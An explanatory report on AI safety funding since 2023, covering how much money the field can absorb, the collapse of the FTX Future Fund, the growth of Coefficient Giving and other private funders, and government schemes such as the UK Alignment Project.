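# AI safety funding since 2023 and the field's capacity to use it

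## What does it take for a field to absorb money, and where did AI safety stand in 2023?

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, especially from very advanced systems. Some people in the field do technical research, such as how to make an AI system follow its user's intentions. Others work on laws and standards, or run courses and fellowships that bring in newcomers. AI companies pay for their own safety teams. Philanthropic foundations fund much of the work elsewhere, and governments, universities and individual donors fund the rest. Money for the field has grown several-fold since 2023. Over the same period, funders have complained that too few people are able to use the money or hand it out, while many applicants have complained that they could not raise any. Whether both complaints can be true depends on how the field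 turns money into work.

Economists have long argued over a similar problem in foreign aid. *Aid absorption* (Haider 2018), a review of that literature for the British government, found two uses of the term "absorptive capacity". Some writers mean how fast a recipient can spend, so they count a long lag between the approval of aid and its payment as a lack of capacity. Others use the term in a more classical sense, in which capacity runs out as each additional dollar does less good. The classical sense suits AI safety better, since almost anyone can spend money quickly on poor work. In this sense, absorptive capacity is the amount a field can spend in a given period while each further dollar still does enough good to justify spending it.

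How much money a field can absorb depends on the funding bar, which is the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will still make a grant. The funder sets this bar, and an organisation's room for more funding is the extra money it could use above it. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2021) illustrated the idea with three hypothetical grants. Two were for $5 million each and were eight times as cost-effective as giving cash to poor households, and one was for $20 million and was only as cost-effective as cash. If the bar is eight times cash, there is room for $10 million. If the bar drops to the level of cash, there is room for $30 million, even though the charities are the same. A claim that a field "cannot absorb" some sum is therefore incomplete without a stated bar.

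Any measure of absorption also depends on which money it counts. A pledge is a stated intention to give, a commitment is an approved grant, and a disbursement is money actually paid out. Even after a disbursement, the recipient may hold the money for a year before spending it on salaries. The simplest measure of absorption that Haider describes divides what recipients spent in a year by what donors offered, but a low ratio doesn't show where the money was held up.

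### From a grant to a piece of work

A grant needs an idea worth funding, a founder or team to carry it out, managers, staff, and someone at the funder to investigate and approve it. Barder (2006), in *Are the planned increases in aid too much of a good thing?*, made the same point about medicine, arguing that donated drugs do little for a country without doctors and nurses to diagnose patients and administer the drugs. He noted that skilled people are the input most often in short supply.

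An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a research team costs $2 million a year and that eleven people in the field can lead one well. The number of good teams, N, is then the smallest of three quantities:

N = min(M / c, L, G)

Here M is the year's money, c is the cost of a team, L is the number of capable leads, and G is the number of grants that funders' staff can investigate in a year. In an example where M is $20 million and G is 20, the money pays for ten teams at $2 million each and is the scarcest input. If each team produces ten units of useful work, the field produces 100.

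If the money doubles to $40 million, it could pay for twenty teams, but only one more capable lead is available. The eleventh team adds ten units of work. If funders still spend the remaining $18 million on nine teams whose leads are not ready, and each team produces two units, they get another 18. Doubling the money has then increased the work by 28 percent. Extrapolating from the old average of five units per $1 million would have predicted a 100 percent increase. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Room for more funding* warns against this error.

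Suppose instead that the funders require at least three units per $1 million. The nine weaker teams would yield only one, so the field's absorptive capacity is $22 million and the other $18 million goes unspent. Nine applicants would then correctly report that they cannot get money, while the funders would correctly report that they cannot find good applicants. If the funders' staff could investigate only ten grants a year, the eleventh team would also go without money, despite its capable lead. Haider's account of absorptive capacity in the aid literature likewise includes donors' ability to judge recipients and design sensible projects.

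Real teams are less rigid than the formula. A strong manager can make up for some of what a lead lacks, and extra computing power may help a team that cannot hire. Money can also increase the supply of leads. If $6 million of the idle money trained three more leads over two years, the field could then use $28 million a year at the same bar. Barder makes a similar argument for optimism about aid. Donors spent about $50 million on HIV/AIDS in 1987, when few doctors or nurses in poor countries knew how to treat the disease, and about $8.9 billion in 2006. Part of that money trained the people needed to use such large sums. But the growth took almost two decades, and the spending totals do not show how well the last billion worked. Haider also cites research on public investment in developing countries which found that projects begun during a rapid increase in spending succeed slightly less often.

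### What lagging capacity would look like

Nobody can directly observe a field's capacity to absorb money. Five signs would suggest that it lags behind the supply of money, though each can also have other causes: unspent budgets, falling standards for grants, larger grants to the same recipients, rising pay and unfilled posts.

A surplus in one year may reflect the timing of donations more than anything about the recipients. GiveWell expected to have $560 million available in 2021 but to find only $450 million of needs that met its standards, so it planned to carry money over. It expected to find better grants within a few years than it could make at once, and it said the main obstacle was its own shortage of researchers to find them. By 2023 GiveWell was short of money, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023), a survey of funders' public statements.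 ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given sum.) GiveWell then expected several hundred million dollars a year less than it had once forecast, mainly because its largest backer planned to give it less.

A falling funding bar is even harder to interpret. A competent funder lowers its bar when its budget grows, because it has to go further down its list of grants. GiveWell says it adjusts its bar to the money available, and in 2021 it set aside up to $100 million for grants between five and eight times as cost-effective as cash transfers. A falling bar is a sign of a lag only if it drops steeply for a modest increase in spending, and outsiders can seldom see where a funder's bar is.

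Funders may give larger grants to the same recipients because they have run out of new places to put money, or because they have learned which organisations do good work. Barder urged aid donors to make projects larger and to scale up the successful ones, because each project has its own appraisal and reporting costs. Some large grants also cover several years. In 2021, Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, gave an academic centre $11 million to cover five years.

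Pay rises when many employers hire from a small pool. In the early 1990s, a World Bank project in Kenya hired advisers, mostly from other government ministries, at $3,000 to $6,000 a month, while a senior economist in the civil service earned about $250. Much of the money moved skilled people from one public job to another. In AI safety, though, researchers' salaries depend heavily on employers outside the nonprofit sector. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023) put the median salary at about $200,000 at Google DeepMind and $360,000 at Anthropic, two companies that build advanced AI. A charity that raises its salaries to compete with them may be paying the going rate for people it could not otherwise hire.

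Every growing organisation has unfilled posts. Open Philanthropy's catastrophic risk teams were hiring for 16 roles in the autumn of 2023, which could mean that good candidates were scarce or that the teams had decided to expand. How long posts stay open, and whether higher pay would fill them, is better evidence of a shortage than the number of posts advertised. Rising pay without rising headcount would be stronger evidence than either sign alone.

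### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The 2023 baseline reflects the sudden loss of the Future Fund, a charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million and up to $1 billion that year, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. It committed much less, at least to AI safety. McAleese counted about $32 million of grants between February and August 2022, and cautioned that the figure could be too high if the fund had failed to pay many of them.

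On 10 November 2022, the entire FTX Future Fund team resigned. In their letter, quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), they wrote that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Recipients then had to return many of the donations made after 11 August.

*Observations on the funding landscape* estimated that FTX's collapse reduced expected future giving by several hundred million dollars a year across all the causes that effective altruists support. The fund had never given to AI safety at that rate. One participant in a forum discussion in July 2023 argued that FTX's money and its low bar had encouraged people to enter the field and start projects, and that many of them were still looking for support after the money had gone. The bar may not have been low, since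 McAleese reported that the fund seemed to have accepted only about 4 percent of applications, but a fund with so much money to offer will also attract many weak applications.

### The field's money in 2023

McAleese's overview, revised in January 2024, gives the most useful picture of 2023. He counted only work on risks from advanced AI and left out research on bias, privacy and jobs. For comparison, he included other people's earlier estimates of about $9 million for 2017 and about $40 million for 2019. His own figures for 2023 are of very different kinds.

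| Source of money | 2023 figure | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | about $46 million | Approved grants, some of them for several years |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $30 million | Approved grants |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $4.3 million | Approved grants, with AI safety put at two-thirds of the total |
| Safety teams inside four AI companies | about $32 million (range $19–54 million) | A model built on guessed team sizes and salaries |
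| Universities | about $11 million | $10 million from a US government research programme, plus a rough estimate |
| Frontier Model Forum's AI safety fund | $10 million | An announcement by an industry body in October 2023 |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million | An announcement in December 2023 |
| Individual donors | about $2 million | A rough estimate |

These add up to roughly $145 million. About $20 million of that was announced in the last quarter of 2023, too late to pay for much work that year, and the company figure depends on rough guesses, such as "10 to 40" safety staff at Anthropic. A reader of the overview used a few more sources and got $189 million. The most certain part of the total is the grants from the three philanthropic funds, which come to about $80 million.

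Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made more than half of those grants by value. Nearly all its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. In addition to making its own grants, it put $5 million into the US government programme and, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023) report, supplied about 45 percent of that fund's 2022 money. The fund makes small grants to individuals and new projects. The second-largest funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, relied mainly on Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Most of the philanthropic money therefore came from two fortunes, and a change of mind or a staffing problem at one organisation could alter how much the whole field could absorb.

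AI safety funding was probably low in 2023. In the same July 2023 discussion, a participant estimated Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants for 2022 at over $70 million, compared with McAleese's figure of $46 million for 2023. McAleese had projected in July that the major funders would give about 30 percent less than the year before. *Observations on the funding landscape* questioned the size of the drop but called some decline likely. The comparison is rough because multi-year grants make annual totals uneven, but growth will look somewhat steeper when measured from 2023 than from 2022.

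### Money or people?

For some years, the usual view was that AI safety needed more people before it could absorb more money. Wentworth (2023), in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, wrote that grantmakers in alignment (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) had generally been able to fund every project they found promising and still have money left. He said in July 2023 that this had reversed "within the past month or two", but admitted relying mostly on word of mouth. His one concrete example was a funding round by Lightspeed Grants, a new programme with about $5 million to give, which he had heard received far more promising applications than it could fund. The round drew around 600 applications, but that total is weak evidence of a shortage because nobody outside the programme knew how many of the rejected applications met its standard.

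The Long-Term Future Fund's accounts are better evidence, because they show a funder without money for projects it had recently thought worth supporting. The fund had been spending about $1 million a month in the spring, and on 3 July 2023 it held $992,870, enough for about one month of grants. It wanted at least $10 million for the coming year. It had already raised its bar for grants after the loss of FTX's money, and it estimated that the new bar would have excluded 28 percent of the grants it made earlier in 2022.

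Open Philanthropy's limit was instead its capacity to evaluate grants (G in the example above). It said that a lack of good opportunities had historically limited its spending on catastrophic risks, but that these areas had now matured enough to use more money productively. Yet in September 2023 Ajeya Cotra, who ran its grants for technical AI safety and was the only grantmaker there working mainly on technical research, said that all of its teams working on AI were understaffed and could not evaluate every plausible proposal. In the replies to Wentworth's post, one participant who had asked Open Philanthropy's staff about the bottleneck reported hearing that they had too few qualified grantmakers. Another objected that the organisation had publicly raised its bar for grants because less money was available overall, as one would expect if money were the limit. Money may have set the bar while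 staff time limited how many proposals were compared with it.

Individual applicants went short of funding partly because a small grant to an unknown person can take about as much checking as a large one to an established organisation. When there are too few grantmakers, large grants are a better use of their time, so individual applicants wait. By one participant's count, Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants in 2022, averaging about $1.3 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund made 135, averaging $38,000.

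Not all recipients considered money the main constraint either. A member of FAR AI, a nonprofit research group, wrote in the same discussion that it could "definitely use more funding" but would still, at the margin, rather hire a person above its bar than have that person take a well-paid job and donate. He added that the choice was much closer than it used to be. McAleese thought that experienced leaders might be the scarcest input. He cited the summer 2023 round of SERI MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers. About 60 of 460 applicants got in, and he estimated that the round cost less than $1 million. Neither applicants nor money seemed scarce, so he guessed that the limit was the supply of people who could mentor participants or build another such programme. The figures fit his guess, but they could also mean that most applicants were weak.

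Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, knew of perhaps $20 million to $100 million in additional donations to AI safety for 2024, though it called this estimate very rough. *Observations on the funding landscape* argued that, if such sums were coming, the field needed more capable grantmakers, and more people who could introduce new donors to them, to use the money well.

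## How much have private funders' grants grown since 2023?

Private grants for AI safety grew several-fold between 2023 and 2026, and most of the increase came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training, fellowships, events and other spending that brings people into a field). In September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year, about six times the 2024 figure. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

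The billion-dollar figure is a forecast. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that its AI giving might not "increase dramatically in 2026", because some of its teams would be creating organisations that could use large sums in 2027 and 2028. By May, one of its team leaders expected to move about $1 billion for AI in 2026 from Good Ventures alone, plus more from dozens of other donors whom Coefficient Giving advises (Muehlhauser, 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*). The forecast looks attainable. To reach $1 billion, the organisation needed to commit about $59 million a month outside August, twice its monthly average for 2025.

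Coefficient Giving cited two main reasons for the increase. It thought AI capable of transforming society might arrive within a few years, and it expected a wave of new donors. Some of the 2026 spending is therefore meant to help organisations grow before those donors' money arrives.

All of these figures are commitments, and some of the grants cover several years. Redwood Research, for example, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Grantees' spending has probably grown more slowly than these commitments.

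### The missing 2023 figure

Coefficient Giving's series begins in 2024 and can't safely be compared with the usual figure for 2023, McAleese's estimate of $46 million. McAleese was counting from outside and may have left out field-building grants that the newer series includes, so dividing $1 billion by that estimate, which gives growth of more than twentyfold, is not a reliable measure. The difference could be large, because technical safety research made up only $46 million of the $168 million in 2024, according to the Coefficient Giving letter. The match with McAleese's 2023 figure is a coincidence. Technical research then rose to $157 million in 2025.

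The 2024 figure was also low by the organisation's own standards. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) called that year's spending on technical safety "too slow" and wrote that the organisation was now trying to catch up. He blamed difficulty in hiring senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier grants. Part of the sixfold growth since 2024 therefore makes up for slow spending that year.

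### Why the public grants lists give other totals

Coefficient Giving also publishes lists of its grants, which add up to a different total. Manifund, a platform through which donors fund small projects, added up the 2025 grants for its digest of the field's funders. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 189 grants worth $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI fund and 43 grants worth $85.0 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks. Manifund used the sum, $409 million, as its figure for Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants.

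That sum includes some money for other purposes. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes the second fund as supporting work outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds, including projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement. Leaving the fund out altogether would also be wrong, since it also pays for field-building that helps AI safety. The money for other purposes may partly explain why $351 million is more than the first fund's $324.3 million.

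The lists also omit some grants. Berger explained that they generally exclude those Coefficient Giving recommends to donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied about 15 percent of the funds Coefficient Giving raised or directed in 2024, and over $200 million across all causes in 2025. Some very large grants are missing too. Manifund could not find the Redwood grant, the $160 million for Resolution (a new research organisation), or $10 million for a planned institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety.

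These gaps greatly affect the 2026 total. In mid-October the two lists had 88 grants for the year, worth $287 million, which is less than Coefficient Giving had committed in August alone. Adding the three missing grants brings the total to about $527 million. The rest may not have been published or approved yet, or may have come from other donors. Totals for past years also change. The second fund's 2025 figure fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million in two weeks, apparently because Coefficient Giving had changed the dates or categories of some grants.

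Coefficient Giving's total giving is consistent with the $1 billion figure for AI safety, but the numbers are too loose to confirm it. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that the organisation was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all causes. About half of that was for global health charities recommended by GiveWell, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* also reports $1 billion for those charities. Adding over $1 billion for AI safety and more than $150 million for biosecurity brings the total above $2 billion, before any money for farm animals or economic growth. The most likely explanation is that the $2 billion figure was too low, since Berger told Smith in late August that the organisation had already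 spent more than twice as much as in 2025, when it directed over $1 billion.

The best 2025 figure for measuring growth is $351 million, because Coefficient Giving calculated it on the same basis as its figures for 2024 and 2026. Its description of the series does not mention AI policy, which it also funds, so its total AI funding may be higher.

### The other private funders

The other funders gave far less in 2025, but several planned to grow quickly. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, and Astralis Foundation is a British one that pools money from more than a dozen donors. Lightcone Commons, announced in July 2026, lets several donors fund projects through a shared process. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools donors' money to fill urgent gaps. Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and his wife Wendy. The GTR AI Safety Fund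 belongs to a foundation that the German investor Jan Beckers set up with his sister. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, began making grants on a large scale in 2026.

The Hewlett Foundation (2026), an older American foundation, also announced in July that it "aims to provide" $100 million through 2031 for work on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. It had announced $10 million of exploratory grants in February and planned another $10 million before the end of the year.

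The table gives Manifund's figures as of 1 November 2026, except for the last row.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m, committed | $200m, planned | Mostly other donors' money, given on Longview's advice |
| Macroscopic | $30m, estimated | up to $100m, planned | The plan covers all its causes, including animal welfare |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m, planned | It had "mobilized" over $60m by August |
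| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35m, committed | $64m, committed | Main 2026 round only |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45m, planned | First round, with no published results |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m, estimated | $40m, estimated | No annual accounts |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m, committed | $20m, estimated | No published totals for its 2026 calls |
| BlueDot Impact | almost none | $11m, estimated | About $9m already given |
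| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | $10m, estimated | €50m committed over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6m, spent | $8m, estimated | About $7m already given |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m, committed | $4m, estimated | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund |
| Hewlett Foundation | no figure | $20m, half committed and half planned | Covers three technologies; $100m planned through 2031 |

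The evidence behind these rows varies a lot. Manifund took many of the figures from funders' websites and job advertisements, and one came from private messages.

SFF has the best records. Its annual totals were $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, so its funding barely grew until 2026, when it recommended $63 million in grants in its main round. Most of its money goes to reducing risks from AI. The table excludes the smaller rounds SFF also opened in 2026 for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement.

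Longview's figure for 2026 is much less certain. An *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* from the summer of 2026 put it at $350 million. Manifund reached that estimate by doubling the increase in a running total on Longview's website, which had risen from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. A later figure of $200 million is what Longview "aimed" to move, according to recruitment material it has since removed. Either figure could turn out to be closer. For 2025, Manifund used a staff member's statement that Longview had directed over $60 million, more than twice its 2024 total. A job advertisement gave over $75 million, but that included causes other than AI.

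Astralis's planned $100 million is also uncertain, because money that a fund has "mobilized" may still be with its donors. The $40 million listed for the Tactical Opportunities Fund is even less certain. The fund says it has raised more than $30 million since it began in 2023, so granting $40 million in one year would require a lot of new money. Trace, a separate grants database also run by Manifund, puts the fund's 2026 giving at $25 million.

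GTR's $10 million is a guess at how fast Beckers will pay out €50 million. He would give about €7 million a year if he spread it over seven years, or about €17 million a year over three.

### Adding up the bulletin

Manifund lists 13 funders: the first 11 in the table, Coefficient Giving, and the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Their entries total about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, an apparent growth of more than threefold in a year.

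The 2026 total of $1.85 billion includes both grants and plans. Outsiders can trace about a third of it, $608 million, to grants with at least a published total: $527 million from Coefficient Giving, $63 million from SFF, and about $18 million from BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund (including its predecessor). Funders had probably committed much more by 1 November, since Coefficient Giving publishes late and funders such as Macroscopic publish little, but nobody outside those organisations could confirm it.

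One of the largest estimates is $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reported that the foundation paid out about $7.6 million in 2024 and planned to give at least $1 billion across all its programmes in 2026. In June the foundation was finalising more than $130 million of grants for AI resilience, a programme that includes model safety, biological and cyber defences, and young people's safety. By November it had not published a list of these grants. Without the foundation, the 2026 total is $1.60 billion.

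Some money also appears twice. Manifund warns of this but thinks it does not change the overall picture, and the documented cases support that view. In 2025, Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot's expected $11 million of grants appears again under its own name. The Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $2.8 million through Manifund in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and that money seems to be in two rows. Even if all of this is duplicated, the overlap is less than $17 million, or about 1 percent of the total.

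The overlap could be larger among donors who take advice from more than one organisation. A donor might follow Coefficient Giving's advice on one grant and Longview's on another, or put money into a pooled fund on the advice of either. The funders do not identify enough of the grants in their published totals for an outsider to find the duplicates.

Other omissions make grantmaking in 2025 look smaller than it was. Manifund's table has no 2025 figure for Astralis, which raised and paid out more than $30 million in its first 18 months. GTR's parent foundation has supported AI safety groups since 2023. The table also leaves out the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation that made $7.1 million of grants in 2025. Many smaller donors are missing too, since Trace lists more than 800 funders since 2007.

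Some of the missing funders would belong in a broad total of AI safety funding but not in a narrow one. Hewlett's funding covers three technologies. Humanity AI, a $500 million coalition of funders, has announced its first grants, worth $18 million, for the social and political response to AI. Its programme does not include technical safety, according to *Humanity AI's First $18M*, a post on Granted AI's commercial blog that also reports the grants, so it would be a serious mistake to count the full $500 million as AI safety funding.

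The 2026 entries in the bulletin's summer edition add up to about $1.8 billion, close to the total in the later edition, but several individual estimates changed substantially between the two. Longview's entry fell by $150 million, SFF's rose from $30 million to $64 million, Lightcone's rose from $20 million to $45 million, and Manifund added Astralis at $100 million. These changes offset each other mostly by luck, so the stable total should give readers little confidence in the individual estimates.

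A more careful comparison uses Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2025 and leaves out the OpenAI Foundation. Private grants then rise from about $508 million in 2025 to a forecast $1.60 billion in 2026. If Coefficient Giving meets its forecast of $1 billion but the other funders make no grants beyond those already traced in 2026, the total would still more than double, to about $1.08 billion. It would triple only if most of the other funders also met their forecasts.

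Growth since 2023 is harder to calculate because few of the newer funders have figures for that year. Coefficient Giving, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund together granted about $80 million in 2023 and about $387 million in 2025, nearly five times as much. Almost all of the increase came from Coefficient Giving, and some of it may be due to the wider definition used in its newer figures. SFF granted about the same amount in both years, and the Long-Term Future Fund granted less.

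### Announced money that did not arrive

The clearest case of announced funding that appears not to have arrived is from the Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. The fund once announced that it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety, twice what Schmidt Sciences committed to the field in 2025. Manifund found that this "seems to have not materialized", and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website.

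Money from other funders came late. The Frontier Model Forum's safety fund, announced in October 2023, distributed most of its money during 2024 and 2025. Schmidt Sciences closed three calls for AI safety proposals in 2026 and expected to decide on two of them in the summer. By November it had named no recipients, and none of that money had visibly reached researchers, though this could be an ordinary delay.

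A grant can change after it is published. The total for SFF's main 2026 round fell by about $1.4 million after SFF announced its recommendations. Three days after the announcement, SFF withdrew one recommendation because of the recipient's public statements and said that its donors would not pay the remainder. The same person had already received an earlier, faster grant.

In 2026, however, the larger departures from funders' initial forecasts were upward. SFF expected its main round to distribute $14 million to $28 million, but recommended more than $56 million in grants. Lightcone Commons expected $15 million to $25 million for its first round, then raised its forecast to $45 million. The donations listed at its launch total only about $24 million, including $10 million from Jaan Tallinn that was conditional on others giving the same amount. Its website does not show who will supply the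 rest of the $45 million.

### New channels, old donors

The number of places to apply has grown faster than the number of large donors. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, joined SFF's main round in 2026 as its second funder. Of the $63 million recommended, he is to pay $29.0 million and Tallinn $34.1 million. Tallinn's share nearly equals SFF's total for 2025, so Moskovitz accounts for nearly all of the fund's growth. He also planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, which Tallinn also funds.

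Applicants may still gain because SFF and Lightcone Commons use different assessors from Coefficient Giving, and a group that one set rejects may persuade another. But the new channels offer much less protection against the loss of Moskovitz's support. It is unclear whether his $34 million for the two channels is part of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit.

In the bulletin's totals, Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72 percent in 2025 (69 percent using its own figure of $351 million) to 54 percent in 2026. The fall depends on $650 million in the 2026 total from the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis, all of it planned or estimated rather than visibly granted. Among the grants that outsiders can trace, Coefficient Giving's share is 87 percent. Although that figure overstates its dominance, because it publishes more than several of the other funders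 do, it means that the move towards a wider group of donors was still mostly a forecast in November 2026.

Moskovitz and Tuna have enough money to give $2 billion a year across all causes for about ten years, even if their assets don't grow. Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and, separately, their foundation's assets at about $10 billion.

The value of those assets could still fall. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn have a lot of their wealth invested in AI. Chen founded Manifund and knows many of the field's donors, but he gives no figures for either man's holdings. According to Forbes India, Moskovitz and Tuna's stake in Anthropic, which they had moved into a nonprofit vehicle, was worth an estimated $500 million in mid-November 2025. That was a small part of their wealth at the time.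 Their indirect exposure could be much larger, since a collapse in AI companies' value might also lower other technology firms' share prices.

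## What have governments added?

Governments have added far less grant money than private funders, and some of the money in their schemes is private. The best-documented scheme is the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025. AISI is a government body that assesses the risks of advanced AI. The fund pays for research on alignment and on control, meaning ways to stop an AI system from doing harm even when it tries to.

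### The Alignment Project

AISI started with over £15 million and offered between £50,000 and £1 million per project. Researchers at universities, nonprofits and companies could apply, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 of them and helped those teams improve their plans and budgets, then expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the full proposals. The 60 projects that won grants were in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

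At most 7.5 percent of applications succeeded, close to the 6 percent in a private call that Manifund hosted in 2026. But 59 percent of shortlisted proposals succeeded, so nearly all the rejections came at the first stage, when UK AISI had only short expressions of interest to judge. Its *How to apply* scheduled the first-stage results for one week after the deadline of 10 September 2025. Screening that quickly can remove hundreds of weak applications, but it is also likely to miss some good ones, so the low success rate is a poor measure of how much fundable work AISI turned away.

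By the time AISI announced the awards in February 2026, the fund had grown to £27 million. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million of the increase, and Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and three private funders also joined. At the time, the UK government described the £27 million as "available" and planned a second round for the summer. By August, AISI said in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It also said that it had awarded over £27 million in the first round alone.

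If so, the average grant was about £450,000, and the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 of the 60 projects. Applications had closed five months before AISI announced the new partners, so the extra money went to proposals it already had. Without the reviewers' scores, outsiders can't tell whether AISI had more good proposals than it could first afford or accepted weaker ones as its budget grew.

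Much of this money may still be unspent. AISI pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones, and considers advance payments only in exceptional cases. A team that won £450,000 in February could have received much less than that by November. Payment in arrears protects taxpayers if a project fails, but a small nonprofit without reserves has to find the first month's salaries elsewhere.

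### Public and private money in one fund

The Alignment Project is a pooled fund, meaning that several backers support one call for proposals. Applicants fill in one form, and AISI runs the selection. The public backers include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes government research money. The private backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services. Backers can contribute things other than cash. *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (Tech.eu, 2025) reports that the offer at launch included venture capital for startups and £5 million of Amazon cloud credits. If the £27 million includes those credits, no more than £22 million of it is cash.

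The main attraction for private donors is that AISI finds and judges the projects. Pooling funds can therefore ease a shortage of grantmakers as well as money. It also lets a government scheme grow without waiting for the next public budget, as the Alignment Project did in February.

People outside the coalition cannot tell how much of the £27 million fund came from governments, because most partners' shares are not public. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total. Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund also contributed, and both appear in the private totals for the field, so treating the full £27 million as new government money would count some of it twice.

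Company money raises a separate concern, because AISI assesses the kind of AI systems that some of its backers build. Researchers get the money through AISI, so they need not ask OpenAI directly for funding to study the weaknesses of OpenAI's models. But if companies supplied much of the grant programme's budget, AISI would still have a reason to keep them happy. There is no public evidence that such an incentive affected the 60 awards.

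### The other government schemes

| Scheme | Budget | What it pays for, and who may apply | Awards by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (UK) | £27m, partly private | Alignment and control research by universities, nonprofits and companies worldwide | About 60 |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants (UK) | about £4m | Research on risks to the services and infrastructure that use AI | 20 |
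| Challenge Fund (UK) | £5m | AISI's priority topics, for universities, research bodies and nonprofits worldwide | No known public list |
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59m | Research towards mathematical guarantees of safety | No known public total |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | $10.9m, partly private | Basic research on safe machine learning, mainly at universities | $10.9m |
| AI Forge (US) | about $1.5m per project | Research for national security, led by US universities | None announced |

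AISI ran the systemic grants with UKRI and planned to make about 20, each worth up to £200,000 over a year, according to UK AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, a post on Granted AI's commercial blog, reported that AISI had awarded all 20, for a total of about £4 million. That is exactly 20 times the maximum grant, so the true total may be lower. The awards are probably older than the post, because UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, prepared for that fund's 2025 round, already included answers to people whom the systemic programme had rejected.

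The Challenge Fund is harder to assess. The UK government (2025) opened it in March 2025 and promised to announce the winners within 12 weeks. Grants were to range from £50,000 to £200,000, and applicants had to propose research that would not otherwise happen, according to UK AISI's *AISI Challenge Fund*. Without a list of winners, it is unclear how much of the fund's £5 million budget was awarded.

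Safeguarded AI has the largest documented budget of these schemes, at £59 million (about $79 million). It is a programme of ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which also backs the Alignment Project. AISI's initial £15 million (about $20 million) for the Alignment Project was less than half of the $46 million that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder, later said it had committed to technical safety research in 2024. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's 2024 funding for technical alignment and oversight projects at only about $12 million, which is less than AISI's sum, probably because it defined the work more narrowly.

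Canada supports the Alignment Project through its AI Safety Institute and through CIFAR, a research organisation. Neither amount is public, but the £27 million already includes both, so adding them would count them twice.

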